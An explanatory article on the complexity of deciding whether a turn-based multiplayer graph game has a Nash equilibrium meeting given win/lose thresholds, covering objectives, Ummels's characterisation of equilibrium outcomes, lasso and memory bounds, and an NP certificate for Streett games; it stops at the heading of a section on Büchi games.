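# The constrained Nash equilibrium existence problem in turn-based games: its complexity and its use in verification

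## What does the constrained existence problem ask?

The constrained Nash equilibrium existence problem is a decision problem in algorithmic game theory about games that never end, in which each of several players either wins or loses. The task is to decide whether the players can choose plans under which certain specified players win, certain others lose, and no player has a reason to change plans alone. Plans that meet the last condition form a Nash equilibrium. Computer scientists study the problem because it lets them reason about systems whose parts have different owners and aims.

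Most earlier work on games in verification, the field that proves programs correct, used only two players, a system and its environment, where the environment wins exactly when the system fails. *Equilibria in Multiplayer Graph Games* (Brice, 2025) gives the example of a controller for a hydroelectric dam. The controller has to prevent a flood whatever the weather does, so it makes sense to treat the weather as an opponent. A whole power grid, however, has an operator, competing producers and many consumers, whose interests differ but are not opposite. A game between one system and one opponent cannot express, for instance, the requirement that a dam's owner should not profit from running it unasked just to take sales from a competitor.

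### Games on graphs

A turn-based game is played on a finite directed graph in which each vertex belongs to one player. A token starts on a fixed vertex, and at each step the owner of the current vertex moves it along an outgoing edge of their choice. Every vertex has at least one outgoing edge, so the token can always move; a vertex where nothing more can happen has an edge to itself. The resulting infinite path is a play, and a finite path from the starting vertex is a history. No real system runs for ever, but Brice defends the idealisation by arguing that nobody can easily bound the number of power requests a dam will receive in its working life.

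One small game is enough to show most of the ideas. It has five vertices, v0, v1, a, b and c, and two players. The token starts on v0, which belongs to player 1, who moves it to a or to v1. Player 2 owns v1 and moves the token from there to b or to c. The vertices a, b and c each have only an edge back to themselves, so it does not matter who owns them. This leaves three plays:

- v0 a a a …
- v0 v1 b b b …
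- v0 v1 c c c …

Both players want to visit b infinitely often. Brice describes a situation with the same structure, in which two people can sign a document one after the other and earn money only if both sign. Moving to v1 represents the first signature, and moving to b represents the second.

Each player has an objective, which is a set of plays. A player wins a play and gets payoff 1 if the play is in their objective; otherwise, their payoff is 0. The payoff vector of a play lists the payoffs of all players. In the five-vertex game, the plays listed above have payoff vectors (0,0), (1,1) and (0,0), in that order. Both players have the same objective in this game, but they can still lose.

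### Strategies and equilibria

A pure strategy for a player maps each history ending in one of that player's vertices to a next vertex. The choice may depend on the whole history, not just the token's current position, so a player can react to something that happened long ago. A mixed strategy instead assigns probabilities to the next vertices. A strategy profile σ contains one strategy for each player. If all the strategies are pure, the profile produces exactly one play, called its outcome.

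The profile σ is a Nash equilibrium if no player i who loses under σ can win by switching to another strategy τ while the others keep theirs. We only need to check the losing players, because a player who already wins cannot do better.

In the five-vertex game each player has one real decision, which gives four profiles.

| Player 1 moves from v0 to | Player 2 would move from v1 to | Payoffs | Nash equilibrium? |
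|---|---|---|---|
| a | b | (0,0) | No: player 1 can switch to v1 and win |
| a | c | (0,0) | Yes |
| v1 | b | (1,1) | Yes |
| v1 | c | (0,0) | No: player 2 can switch to b and win |

The game therefore has one equilibrium in which both players lose and another in which both win. The losing one (second row) is stable because neither player can do better by changing strategy alone. If player 1 moved to v1, player 2 would move to c. Player 2 could plan to move to b instead, but this would have no effect because the token never reaches v1.

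The first two rows have the same outcome, v0 a a a …, but only one of them is an equilibrium. They differ only in what player 2 would do at a vertex that the token never visits. Whether strategies form an equilibrium therefore depends even on choices that are never played. Most games have infinitely many strategies, so a table like this one cannot list them all. Algorithms instead test whether a play can be the outcome of an equilibrium.

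### The standard objectives

An objective could be any set of plays, but an algorithm needs one with a finite description. The usual choice is an omega-regular objective, which a finite automaton reading infinite words can recognise. The table defines the standard kinds and shows whether the play p q r q r q r … satisfies each one. This play visits vertex p once and then alternates between vertices q and r forever.

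| Objective | A player wins if the play | On the play p q r q r … |
|---|---|---|
| Reachability | visits a target set at least once | Target {p}: win |
| Safety | never visits a bad set | Bad set {p}: loss |
| Büchi | visits a target set infinitely often | Target {q}: win; target {p}: loss |
| Co-Büchi | visits a bad set only finitely often | Bad set {p}: win; bad set {q}: loss |
| Parity | has an even number as the least priority that occurs infinitely often, where each vertex carries a priority | Priorities 1, 2, 3 for p, q, r: win; priorities 0, 1, 2: loss |
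| Streett | satisfies, for every pair (Q, R) on a list: if it visits Q infinitely often, it also visits R infinitely often | Pair ({q}, {r}): win; pair ({q}, {p}): loss |
| Rabin | satisfies, for some pair (Q, R) on a list: it visits Q infinitely often and R only finitely often | Pair ({q}, {p}): win; pair ({q}, {r}): loss |
| Muller | visits infinitely often exactly the vertices of some set on a list | List containing only {q, r}: win; only {p, q, r}: loss |

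A Streett objective is the natural way to write a fairness requirement, such as that every client that keeps asking keeps getting answers. A play meets the Rabin objective with the same pairs exactly when it fails the Streett objective. Büchi and co-Büchi objectives are parity objectives with two priorities. In a Büchi objective, the target set has priority 0 and everything else has priority 1. In a co-Büchi objective, the bad set has priority 1 and everything else has priority 2. Bouyer, Brenguier and colleagues (2015), in *Pure Nash Equilibria in Concurrent Deterministic Games*, specify Muller objectives by colouring the vertices and listing sets of colours, which can make the description exponentially shorter.

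Every omega-regular objective can be converted into a parity objective. *The Computational Complexity of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (2026) describes how one translates the requirement, for example a temporal logic formula, into a deterministic parity automaton and runs it alongside the game. Each vertex of the new game records both the token's position and the automaton's state. The resulting game has a parity objective, but it can be much larger than the original.

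All of these objectives except reachability and safety are prefix-independent, meaning that adding or removing a finite beginning of a play never changes who wins. In the example, the single visit to p matters only for reachability and safety.

In some texts, parity objectives depend on the greatest priority instead of the least. Ummels (2008), in *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Infinite Multiplayer Games*, describes a co-Büchi objective by its good set, in which the play must eventually stay, while the table uses the bad set. Both descriptions define the same objectives. Ummels also uses "multiplayer Streett game" to mean a game in which every player has a Streett objective. This generally excludes the ordinary two-player Streett game, because the opponent there has the opposite objective, which is a Rabin objective.

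### Three decision problems

Bouyer and colleagues distinguish three questions about a game with a fixed starting vertex. With k players who only win or lose, they come to this:

- The value problem. Given a player i and a threshold t in {0, 1}, does player i have a strategy that guarantees a payoff of at least t, whatever the others do? For t = 0 the answer is always yes, so the real question is whether player i can force a win.
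- The existence problem. Does the game have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium?
- The constrained existence problem. Given two vectors x and y in {0, 1}^k, does the game have a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium whose payoff vector z satisfies x_i ≤ z_i ≤ y_i for every player i?

Player i must win if both thresholds are 1 (x_i = y_i = 1) and must lose if both are 0 (x_i = y_i = 0). If x_i = 0 and y_i = 1, either result is allowed. The fourth combination, x_i = 1 and y_i = 0, cannot be satisfied. In the five-vertex game, the answer is yes for x = y = (1,1) and x = y = (0,0), but no for x = y = (1,0), because no play lets player 1 win and player 2 lose.

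Ummels's version of the problem also allows equilibria in mixed strategies. Ummels proved that this doesn't change the answer when every threshold is 0 or 1, so the restriction to pure strategies loses no generality here.

The other two problems are special cases of the third. Setting every x_i to 0 and every y_i to 1 removes all constraints and leaves the existence problem. The value problem arises when we ask whether a two-player game that exactly one player wins has an equilibrium in which player 1 wins. If player 1 can force a win, such an equilibrium exists. If not, player 2 can force a win, because Donald Martin proved that one of the players always can in such games with omega-regular objectives (and in many others). No equilibrium then has player 1 winning, since player 2 would switch to the winning strategy. Constrained existence is therefore at least as hard as deciding who wins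 a two-player game.

### Why the existence of an equilibrium is not enough

In turn-based games with omega-regular objectives the existence problem has a trivial solution, since the answer is always yes. Krishnendu Chatterjee, Rupak Majumdar and Marcin Jurdziński proved that every such game has a Nash equilibrium in pure strategies, and they gave an algorithm that computes one. (Once players move simultaneously, the guarantee fails.)

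The reason is simple when the objectives are prefix-independent. A player's winning region is the set of vertices from which that player can force a win against all the others together. Suppose every player moves arbitrarily until the token enters their own winning region, then switches to a winning strategy. Any player whose region the token enters then wins. A player who loses has been outside their region for the whole play, so by Martin's theorem the other players can jointly keep that player from winning from any point of the play. The strategies therefore include one more rule, which is that if a player deviates, all the others play jointly to keep that player from winning. A loser now gains nothing by deviating, so the profile is an equilibrium. The argument also works for other omega-regular objectives once the graph tracks the states of the automata.

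Choosing moves arbitrarily can lead to a worse equilibrium. In the five-vertex game, player 1 cannot force a win from v0, since player 2 might move to c, so the construction can send player 1 to either a or v1. If it picks v1, the token enters player 2's winning region, player 2 moves to b, and both win. If it picks a, the added rule makes c player 2's response to any deviation, and the result is the equilibrium in which both lose. Either outcome meets the requirement to find some equilibrium. Ummels made this criticism of the algorithm of Chatterjee and colleagues, which may return an equilibrium where all players lose even though others exist where all of them win.

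Thresholds let the user state which equilibria are acceptable. With a solver for the constrained problem, the user can also use them to find a maximal equilibrium, one whose set of winners no other equilibrium strictly extends. The user starts with x = (0, …, 0) and y = (1, …, 1), then goes through the players one at a time, raising x_i to 1 and checking whether an equilibrium still exists. If none does, the user resets x_i to 0. After k checks, x is the payoff vector of a maximal equilibrium. For the five-vertex game, this gives (1,1).

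### How to measure the difficulty

Results about these problems are stated in terms of complexity classes, which group problems by the resources an algorithm needs to solve them as the input grows. Bouyer and colleagues list examples from the value problem for nearly every class relevant here.

- P contains the problems that an algorithm can solve in a number of steps polynomial in the size of the input; deciding whether a player can force a win is in P for reachability, safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives.
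- NP contains the problems in which every yes-answer has a short certificate that an algorithm can check in polynomial time, as with Rabin objectives, where the certificate is a winning strategy that looks only at the current vertex.
- coNP is the mirror image, with short certificates for the no-answers, and Streett objectives are the example.
- UP ∩ coUP contains the problems in which both kinds of answer have a certificate and the checking procedure accepts exactly one certificate per input; Jurdziński placed two-player parity games here.
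- PSPACE contains the problems that an algorithm can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes, and Muller objectives lead to such a problem.
- P with parallel NP queries contains the problems that a polynomial-time algorithm can solve if it may send one batch of questions to a solver for NP problems, fixing all the questions before it sees any of the answers. No value problem on the list needs this class, but parity games with simultaneous moves do once the question is about equilibria.

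A problem is hard for a class if it is at least as difficult as every problem in the class, and complete if it also belongs to the class. The value problem is complete for NP with Rabin objectives, for coNP with Streett objectives and for PSPACE with Muller objectives. An NP-complete problem has a polynomial-time algorithm only if P = NP, which is still an open question, as *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), on the blog Computational Complexity, explains. An NP-complete problem does not necessarily need exponential time. *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), from the same blog, refers to an algorithm that refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that satisfiability of Boolean formulas, a standard NP-complete problem, takes exponential time in the worst case. Brice cautions that in practice people often run exponential-time algorithms instead of polynomial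 ones that are awkward to implement or slow on small inputs.

Two-player parity games are now known to be in P, by a result more recent than most of the literature on equilibria. Older papers give the weaker bound UP ∩ coUP, which meant that the games were probably not NP-hard, as *Deciding Parity Games in Quasi-Polynomial Time* notes, but for decades nobody knew a polynomial-time algorithm. In November 2026 Lu, Xiao and Fang, in *A Polynomial Algorithm for Stochastic Mean-Payoff Games*, gave one for a related family. In a mean-payoff game every edge carries a reward, and one player tries to make the long-run average reward large while the other tries to make it small. Their algorithm covers games with any fixed number of random vertices. It therefore also solves parity games in polynomial time, because these reduce in polynomial time to mean-payoff games with no random vertices, a link that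 *A Quasipolynomial Algorithm for ℓ∞ Contractions* (2026) includes in its map of related problems. In a parity game with n vertices and greatest priority d, the reduction can give each edge that leaves a vertex of priority p the reward n^(d−p) if p is even and −n^(d−p) if p is odd. On any cycle without repeated vertices, the least priority then outweighs all the others together, so the sum of the rewards is positive exactly when that priority is even.

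### Where the problem comes from

The corresponding question was studied earlier for one-shot games, in which each player makes a single choice and a table gives the payoffs. Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm had shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether a two-player one-shot game has an equilibrium in which player 1's payoff is at least a given amount. For games on graphs, Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński had already shown that it is NP-hard to decide whether a game with reachability objectives has an equilibrium in which all players win, which is one case of the constrained problem. Their games had simultaneous moves, but Ummels observed that a modified version of the proof covers turn-based games.

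Ummels introduced the general form with two threshold vectors. In 2006, Ummels posed it for subgame-perfect equilibria, a stricter kind that must remain stable after every history, and proved it decidable for omega-regular objectives. In 2008, Ummels showed that for ordinary Nash equilibria the problem is NP-complete when all players have co-Büchi, parity or Streett objectives, and in P when they all have Büchi objectives. The difference between Büchi and co-Büchi is surprising at first, since the two-player value problem is equally easy for both.

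Patricia Bouyer, Romain Brenguier and Nicolas Markey then studied the question in games where players move simultaneously, and Ummels soon joined them as a co-author. Their conference papers from 2010 to 2012 covered reachability objectives, Büchi objectives, and players who rank several objectives. The 2015 article by Bouyer and colleagues combines and extends this work. Its main tool is the suspect game, which reduces the search for an equilibrium among many players to a two-player game. The article credits Ummels with introducing constrained equilibria and states the three decision problems more generally, with plays instead of bits as thresholds, so that the definitions also cover players with finer preferences than winning and losing. Brice's thesis uses the same name, "constrained existence problem", gives each player an interval [x_i, y_i] of acceptable payoffs, and studies the question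 for five notions of equilibrium.

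## Which plays can a Nash equilibrium produce?

Ummels showed that, for prefix-independent objectives, a play is the outcome of some Nash equilibrium if and only if it never visits the winning region of a player who loses it. The thresholds determine which players must win and which must lose, so the question about strategies becomes a search for a path that avoids the losing players' winning regions. All the algorithms for turn-based games carry out this search in some form.

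### Why the test works

For each player i, we define a two-player game in which the other players act as a single opponent, the coalition, whose only aim is to make player i lose. We write W_i for player i's winning region in this game.

Suppose a play fails the test, so some player i loses it even though it visits a vertex v in W_i. Take any profile of pure strategies that produces this play. Player i can follow their strategy until the play reaches v and then switch to one that wins from v. The other players see the same history up to v, so they cannot react earlier, and the new strategy wins whatever they do afterwards. The new play satisfies player i's objective from v onward, so by prefix-independence the whole play does too. Player i therefore gains by switching, and since the profile was arbitrary, no pure equilibrium produces the original play.

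Now suppose a play π passes the test. The following strategies form an equilibrium with outcome π:

1. While the token is still following π, the owner of the current vertex moves it to the next vertex of π.
2. If the token leaves π, the players note who moved it. In a turn-based game there is never any doubt about this, because only the owner of the last vertex on π can have done it. Call this player j.
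3. From then on, everyone except j plays the coalition's best strategy against j, for ever. Player j's own strategy after the deviation can be anything.

*On Relevant Equilibria in Reachability Games* (2019) writes the bookkeeping in step 2 as a function on histories. The function's value is ⊥, for "nobody", as long as the history is a prefix of π. When a player j makes the first move that departs from π, the value changes to j and stays j after that.

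Only a player who loses π could gain by leaving it. Suppose such a player i leaves π at a vertex v. Since π passes the test, v is outside W_i, so player i cannot force a win from v. By Martin's theorem, one side or the other can always force its result, so the coalition can force player i to lose from v. The coalition starts only after player i's move, but its strategy from v still works, because it covers every move player i could make there. Player i therefore loses the rest of the play, and by prefix-independence the whole play.

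Martin's theorem rules out vertices from which neither side has a winning strategy. A play through such a vertex could pass the test even though the other players could not punish a deviation. Martin proved the theorem for all Borel sets, a very large class that includes the omega-regular objectives, and Ummels's characterisation holds for every prefix-independent Borel objective.

Game theorists call these punishing strategies threat or trigger strategies. They are the basis of the folk theorems, according to which, roughly, players in a repeated game can sustain any outcome that gives each of them at least what they could secure alone. *Multiplayer Cost Games with Simple Nash Equilibria* (2012) uses the same construction for players who want to keep a cost low. The definition of a Nash equilibrium does not require that the others would really carry out a punishment.

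### The three plays of the five-vertex game

In the five-vertex game, both players want to visit b infinitely often. Player 1 can force this only from b, because player 2 could move from v1 to c. Player 2 can force it from b and v1, but not from v0, where player 1 could move to a. So W_1 = {b} and W_2 = {v1, b}.

| Play | Who loses? | Does a loser enter their own winning region? | Equilibrium outcome? |
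|---|---|---|---|
| v0 a a a … | Both players | No: v0 and a are in neither region | Yes |
| v0 v1 b b b … | Nobody | There is nothing to check | Yes |
| v0 v1 c c c … | Both players | Yes: v1 is in player 2's region | No |

In the last play, player 1 never enters {b} and cannot do better by deviating alone. Player 2 can do better by deviating alone, and one such player is enough to prevent the play from being the outcome of a Nash equilibrium.

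These answers match the earlier table of strategy profiles. A play passes the test if at least one equilibrium produces it, even if other profiles that produce it are not equilibria.

### When the past matters

Both directions of the proof used prefix-independence, which reachability and safety objectives lack. Main (2023), in *Arena-independent Memory Bounds for Nash Equilibria in Reachability Games*, shows that the same test works for reachability and needs one correction for safety.

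For reachability, suppose player i never reaches their target but passes through a vertex of W_i. They can switch to a winning strategy there and reach the target later, which wins the play whatever came before. Conversely, suppose player i loses and the play stays outside W_i. If they deviate, they have not visited the target before the deviation, and the coalition keeps the token away from it afterwards. Both halves of the proof therefore still work. The past matters only for players who have already reached their target, because they have won and have no reason to deviate wherever the token goes next.

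A safety objective works the other way round, because the loss is final. Once a player has visited a bad vertex, no change of strategy can help them, even if the token later enters a region where they could avoid bad vertices for ever. The test must therefore stop checking a player at their first visit to a bad vertex. For example, suppose that s has a single edge to t, that t has only an edge to itself, and that a player with bad set {s} starts on s. The player loses the only play, s t t t …, but t is in their winning region, so a test that kept checking them would reject the play. Yet the play is an equilibrium outcome, because nobody has a choice in this game.

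Another solution is to build the record of wins and losses into the graph by making a copy of the graph for each possible record. The objectives then become prefix-independent, and the original test applies. With k players, however, there can be 2^k records, and Ummels notes that this kind of translation typically makes a reachability game exponentially larger. The adapted tests avoid this growth because they follow one play at a time, and the record can change at most k times along a play, once for each player.

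### Do mixed strategies allow more?

So far the strategies have been pure. A profile of mixed strategies produces a random play, and a player's payoff is the probability that they win it. Ummels proved that mixed strategies make no difference when all thresholds are 0 or 1, and we can see why from the test.

If a mixed equilibrium meets such thresholds, every player with x_i = 1 wins with probability 1, and every player with y_i = 0 loses with probability 1. The random play therefore has an acceptable payoff vector with probability 1.

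In the deviation from the first half of the proof, player i follows their strategy until the token enters W_i and then switches to a winning strategy. Ummels calculated that this raises the player's probability of winning by exactly the probability that, under the original profile, the token enters W_i and player i still loses. No player can gain by deviating from an equilibrium, so this second probability is 0 for every player, and the random play passes the test with probability 1.

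Since there are finitely many players, these conditions hold together with probability 1, so at least one play satisfies them all. The punishing strategies then make this play the outcome of a pure equilibrium within the same thresholds.

Allowing randomised deviations does not rule out any pure equilibria either. If a player who loses under a pure profile could win with positive probability by randomising, then at least one of the resulting plays would be a win for that player. A pure strategy that makes the player's moves in that play would already be a profitable deviation.

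The result fails for thresholds strictly between 0 and 1. Ummels remarks that it is easy to construct a two-player game that has an equilibrium of payoff (1, r) for every number r from 0 to 1, but whose pure equilibria only have payoff (1, 0) or (1, 1). For example, suppose player 1 chooses between two vertices, p and q, each with only an edge to itself. Player 1 wins every play, while player 2 wins only if the token goes to q. Neither player can gain by deviating, so it is an equilibrium for player 1 to choose by tossing a fair coin, and its payoff is (1, 1/2). If the thresholds are x = y = (1, 1/2), no pure strategy profile meets them. The proof fails at its first step because each individual play has a payoff vector of zeros and ones, which can't meet these thresholds.

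Such thresholds matter most in stochastic games, where chance decides some of the moves. In these games, the constrained problem is undecidable if players may use memory, a known result restated in *ε-Stationary Nash Equilibria in Multi-player Stochastic Graph Games* (2025).

### Why a short lasso is enough

The test lets an algorithm search for a play instead of a strategy for each player. Plays are infinite, but the algorithm only has to consider lassos, which consist of a finite path (the stem) followed by a cycle that repeats for ever.

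In turn-based games with the standard prefix-independent objectives, we can build a lasso from any play π that passes the test. Let n be the number of vertices in the graph, and let U be the set of vertices that π visits infinitely often. From some point on, π stays inside U and keeps returning to every vertex of U, so the token can travel between any two vertices of U without leaving U. The stem of the lasso follows π to U with all loops cut out, which takes fewer than n steps. The cycle visits the vertices of U one after another, again without unnecessary loops, which takes at most n² steps.

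The lasso and π visit the same vertices infinitely often, so they have the same winners. The lasso visits only vertices that π visits, so it also stays outside the losers' winning regions. It therefore passes the test and is an equilibrium outcome.

A cycle sometimes has to be about this long. For example, suppose a graph has a corridor of m vertices whose last vertex has edges to m rooms. Each room is a single vertex with an edge back to the start of the corridor. There are m players, and each wants to visit a different room infinitely often. For all of them to win, the cycle must go through the whole corridor once for each room, which takes m(m + 1) steps. The graph has n = 2m vertices, so this is slightly more than n²/4.

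Bouyer and colleagues proved a more general bound, which also covers reachability and safety objectives and games with simultaneous moves. They assume that each player's preferences depend only on which vertices a play visits at all and which it visits infinitely often. Under this assumption, every equilibrium outcome can be replaced by a lasso whose stem and cycle have at most n² steps each, and which every player finds exactly as good. The standard objectives all satisfy the assumption, but an objective that compares numbers of visits, such as requiring equally many visits to p and to q, does not.

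Their construction copies ρ piece by piece. The target is always the first vertex of ρ that the new path has not yet visited. From its current vertex, the path takes the same edge that ρ took when it last left that vertex before reaching the target. Each move either reaches the target or brings it closer, so the path never visits a vertex twice between one target and the next. Once the path has visited m different vertices, the next new one is at most m steps away. The path therefore visits every vertex of ρ within 1 + 2 + … + (n − 1) = n(n − 1)/2 steps. Bouyer and colleagues build the cycle in the same way from the part of ρ that contains only vertices visited infinitely often, then add the steps needed to join the pieces.

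The new strategies also copy the old ones. Every position on the lasso corresponds to a position on ρ with the same current vertex. If a player deviates from the lasso, the others respond as they would have to the same deviation at the corresponding position on ρ. Up to that point both plays have visited the same vertices, and afterwards they continue identically, so a profitable deviation from the lasso would also have been profitable in the original equilibrium. The argument does not use winning regions, so it still works when players move simultaneously and the others may not know whom to punish.

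*Automated Temporal Equilibrium Analysis* (2020) combines the two ideas for parity objectives. It characterises equilibria by lassos on which the other players can punish any loser who deviates, and it builds the equilibrium strategies from punishing strategies that depend only on the current position.

### How much memory do the strategies need?

A strategy can be implemented only if it has a finite description, usually a finite automaton that reads the vertices the token visits and outputs the next move. The automaton's number of states measures the strategy's memory. If the automaton has only one state, the strategy is memoryless, meaning that its next move depends only on the current vertex.

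Main gives a reachability game in which this is not enough. Players 1 to 4 want to reach t1 to t4 respectively, and the token starts on v0.

| Vertex | Owner | Possible next vertices |
|---|---|---|
| v0 | Player 1 | v1, t2 |
| v1 | Player 3 | v0, v2, v3 |
| v2 | Player 4 | v1, t1, v3 |
| v3 | Player 1 | t3, t4 |
| t1 | No real choice | v2 |
| t2, t3, t4 | No real choice | Itself |

The play v0 v1 v2 t1 v2 v1 v0 t2 t2 … is an equilibrium outcome in which players 1 and 2 win. It needs memory because the token visits v0, v1 and v2 twice and moves to a different successor from each the second time. Player 1 also needs memory to punish deviations. If the token reaches v3 from v1, player 3 must have deviated, so player 1 moves to t4. If it reaches v3 from v2, player 4 must have deviated, so player 1 moves to t3. A fixed choice at v3 would let player 3 or player 4 win by moving to v3.

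Ummels proved an upper bound for Streett games. If an equilibrium within the thresholds exists, then there is one that an automaton with O(kdn) states can carry out for all players together. Here k is the number of players, d is the largest number of Streett pairs in any player's objective, and n is the number of vertices. The O means that the bound holds up to a constant factor. The letters come from different parts of the automaton's job:

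- The factor kd comes from producing the right play. Inside the set U of recurring vertices, the token has to keep visiting certain places so that the winners' conditions hold and the losers' fail. For each of the k players and each of their at most d pairs (Q, R), the automaton steers it to a vertex of Q in U and a vertex of R in U, if there are any.
- The factor n comes from detecting deviations. At each stage of this tour, the automaton needs a state for every vertex so that it can notice when the token has gone somewhere unexpected.
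- Another min(k, n) states are enough to store whom the coalition is punishing. This is a small addition that disappears in the O.

The punishment needs no further memory, because a coalition that plays against a Streett objective has a Rabin objective, for which memoryless strategies suffice to win. If the players have many pairs, cycling through every vertex of U can take fewer states, namely O(n²). For parity objectives, the factor d disappears and O(kn) states are enough. Since every omega-regular objective can be translated into a parity objective with finite memory, finite memory suffices for all omega-regular games with thresholds of 0 and 1.

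These bounds grow with the size of the graph, but Main showed that they don't need to for reachability and safety objectives. The table gives a sufficient number of memory states for each player when all k players have the same kind of objective and the graph has n vertices.

| Objective | Sufficient memory per player |
|---|---|
| Reachability | k² |
| Safety | k² + 2k |
| Büchi | n + k² + k |
| Co-Büchi | n + 2k |

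A reachability game with four players needs at most 16 memory states per player, regardless of the graph's size. The bounds for reachability and safety also hold on infinite graphs.

The automaton saves memory by leaving some deviations unpunished. In a reachability game, Main cuts the play into segments, each of which ends when a new player reaches their target. No vertex occurs twice within a segment, so the segment and the current vertex together determine the next move. The automaton stores only the current segment and the losing player who moved last. If a loser moves the token to another vertex of the same segment, the others carry on from there, which is safe because all these vertices lie outside the loser's winning region. If the token leaves the segment, the automaton stops updating, so the stored player is the one who deviated. The others punish this player until the token returns.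 The four-player example has two segments and two losers, so four memory states are enough.

In a safety game, a loser can exploit this tolerance. Suppose the intended play is v0 v1 v2 v2 …, player 1 wants to avoid v2, and player 1 can move from v1 back to v0. If the others always continue along the segment, player 1 can go back every time and never reach v2. Main deals with this by switching to a play that more players win. All the original winners still win, but a loser may become a winner. The bound for safety therefore covers whether certain players can win, but not whether certain others can be made to lose. Ummels's bound covers both kinds of threshold.

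For Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, any bound on memory must depend on the graph. Main proves this with a two-player game that has p stages and 2p + 2 vertices. At each stage, player 2 can pass the token to player 1 or send it into a trap where both lose. Player 1 can move the token to the next stage or return it to the current stage or any earlier one. Player 2 wins if the token reaches the end, and player 1 wins if it circulates for ever. In any equilibrium that player 2 wins, player 2 must threaten to use the trap as soon as player 1 stops moving the token forward. To recognise this, player 2 has to remember how far the token had come, which takes at least p memory states. With two players and Büchi objectives, Ummels's bound is also proportional to n, so only its constant factor could be improved.

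Randomisation cannot produce new results for thresholds of 0 and 1, but it can sometimes replace memory. Suppose a player at a vertex p can move to q or r, which both lead back to p, and wants to visit q and r infinitely often. A pure memoryless strategy fails because it always makes the same choice. Tossing a coin at every visit to p also needs no memory, and it succeeds with probability 1.

*Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) uses this idea to prove that memoryless equilibria in mixed strategies always exist for any combination of reachability, safety and simple Muller objectives. Simple Muller objectives include Büchi, co-Büchi and parity objectives with priorities 0, 1 and 2. The equilibria are also subgame-perfect, and a polynomial-time algorithm finds them.

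The coin tosses are sometimes unavoidable. In one example, six players stand in a circle and each passes the token to a neighbour. Every second player wants the token to leave their neighbourhood (their vertex and the two next to it), and the others want it to stay in theirs. No choice of fixed directions is an equilibrium from every starting vertex. For more complex Muller objectives, memoryless equilibria may not exist even with randomisation.

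These results show that some equilibrium exists, but not that one exists within given thresholds, and Alluwaym and colleagues note that the constrained problem still requires memory in general. The four-player example shows why randomising cannot always replace memory. Players 1 and 2 can both win only if the token visits t1 before it enters t2, which it can never leave. If player 1 moves from v0 to t2 with a fixed positive probability, the token may go there at once, and player 1 then loses. If that probability is 0, the token never reaches t2, and player 2 loses.

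## How is the problem solved, and how much computation does it take?

An algorithm for the constrained problem in a turn-based game must find the vertices from which a losing player could force a win, and find a lasso that avoids those vertices and has an acceptable payoff vector. With Büchi objectives, both tasks take polynomial time, so the problem is in P. With the other standard objectives, at least one task is hard, and which one determines whether the problem is in NP or in a higher complexity class.

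### A short certificate for Streett games

Ummels proved that the problem is in NP when every player has a Streett objective. This result also covers parity objectives, including Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, because any parity objective can be written as a list of Streett pairs. The list has one pair (Q, R) for each odd priority p, where Q contains the vertices of priority p and R contains the vertices whose priority is even and smaller than p.

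The certificate for a yes-answer has four parts:

1. A payoff vector z within the thresholds.
2. For each player i who loses under z, a set Z_i of vertices that is supposed to contain player i's winning region W_i.
3. For each of these players, a memoryless punishing strategy, which fixes one outgoing edge at every vertex that player i does not own.
4. A set U of vertices, which the play is supposed to visit infinitely often.

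With k players and n vertices, the certificate contains at most k sets and k strategies with at most n entries each, so its length is polynomial. Ummels describes an algorithm that guesses these objects and then checks them, which comes to the same thing. There are three checks:

- Each punishing strategy makes its player lose from every vertex outside Z_i.
- U is strongly connected, meaning that the token can travel from any vertex of U to any other without leaving U (a single vertex needs an edge to itself). U also lies outside all the sets Z_i, and the token can reach it from the starting vertex without entering any of them.
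- U satisfies the Streett objective of every player who wins under z and violates the objective of every player who loses.

The second check is an ordinary graph search, and the third only compares U with each pair on each player's list. The first concerns infinitely many plays, but once we fix the coalition's edges, only player i has choices left. The punishing strategy therefore works if and only if the remaining graph has no path that starts outside Z_i and satisfies player i's objective.

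Allen Emerson and Chin-Laung Lei found a polynomial-time algorithm for this question. It splits the part of the graph that player i can reach into strongly connected components, which are maximal strongly connected sets. If, for every pair (Q, R), a component that contains a vertex of Q also contains a vertex of R, player i can win by cycling through the whole component forever. If this fails for some pair, a path that stays in the component can never visit R, so to win it must eventually stop visiting Q. The algorithm therefore deletes the vertices of Q from the component and splits what is left again. Each deletion removes at least one vertex, so there are at most as many deletions as vertices.

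In the five-vertex game, where both players want to visit b infinitely often, a valid certificate for the thresholds x = y = (0,0) has z = (0,0), Z_1 = {b}, Z_2 = {v1, b} and U = {a}. Player 2 punishes player 1 by moving from v1 to c, and player 1 punishes player 2 by moving from v0 to a.

Each set Z_i may be larger than the winning region W_i. If a punishing strategy works everywhere outside Z_i, then Z_i contains all of W_i, so a play that avoids Z_i also avoids W_i. A set that is too large can therefore make the checker reject a certificate, but it never makes the checker accept wrongly. For example, if Z_2 = {v0, v1, b}, the checker rejects because every play starts inside Z_2. A set that is too small fails the first check. If Z_2 = {b}, for instance, player 1 cannot stop player 2 from moving from v1 to b.

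If the checks succeed, the play that reaches U, stays there and visits each of its vertices infinitely often passes the test for equilibrium outcomes. Conversely, any equilibrium within the thresholds gives a certificate, in which the sets Z_i are the exact winning regions, the strategies are the best punishing strategies, and U is the set of vertices that the outcome visits infinitely often. The certificate also contains everything needed to write down the equilibrium.

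### Why this does not contradict the hardness of Streett games

Deciding whether a player with a Streett objective can force a win against one opponent is coNP-complete. If constrained existence were at least as hard as this problem, an NP algorithm for constrained existence would imply NP = coNP, which is widely believed to be false.

The NP membership result does not apply to the two-player game in the reduction from the value problem, because the opponent there has a Rabin objective.

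The certificate only has to show that the losers cannot force a win. Nils Klarlund proved that the punishing coalition needs no memory, so a list of at most n edges is enough to prove that a player cannot force a win.

A proof that a Streett player can force a win may be much longer, because the winning strategy may need memory that grows exponentially with the number of pairs. The certificate never has to include such a proof, because the winners only have to win when all players follow the agreed play, not against everybody else.

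### A polynomial algorithm for Büchi games

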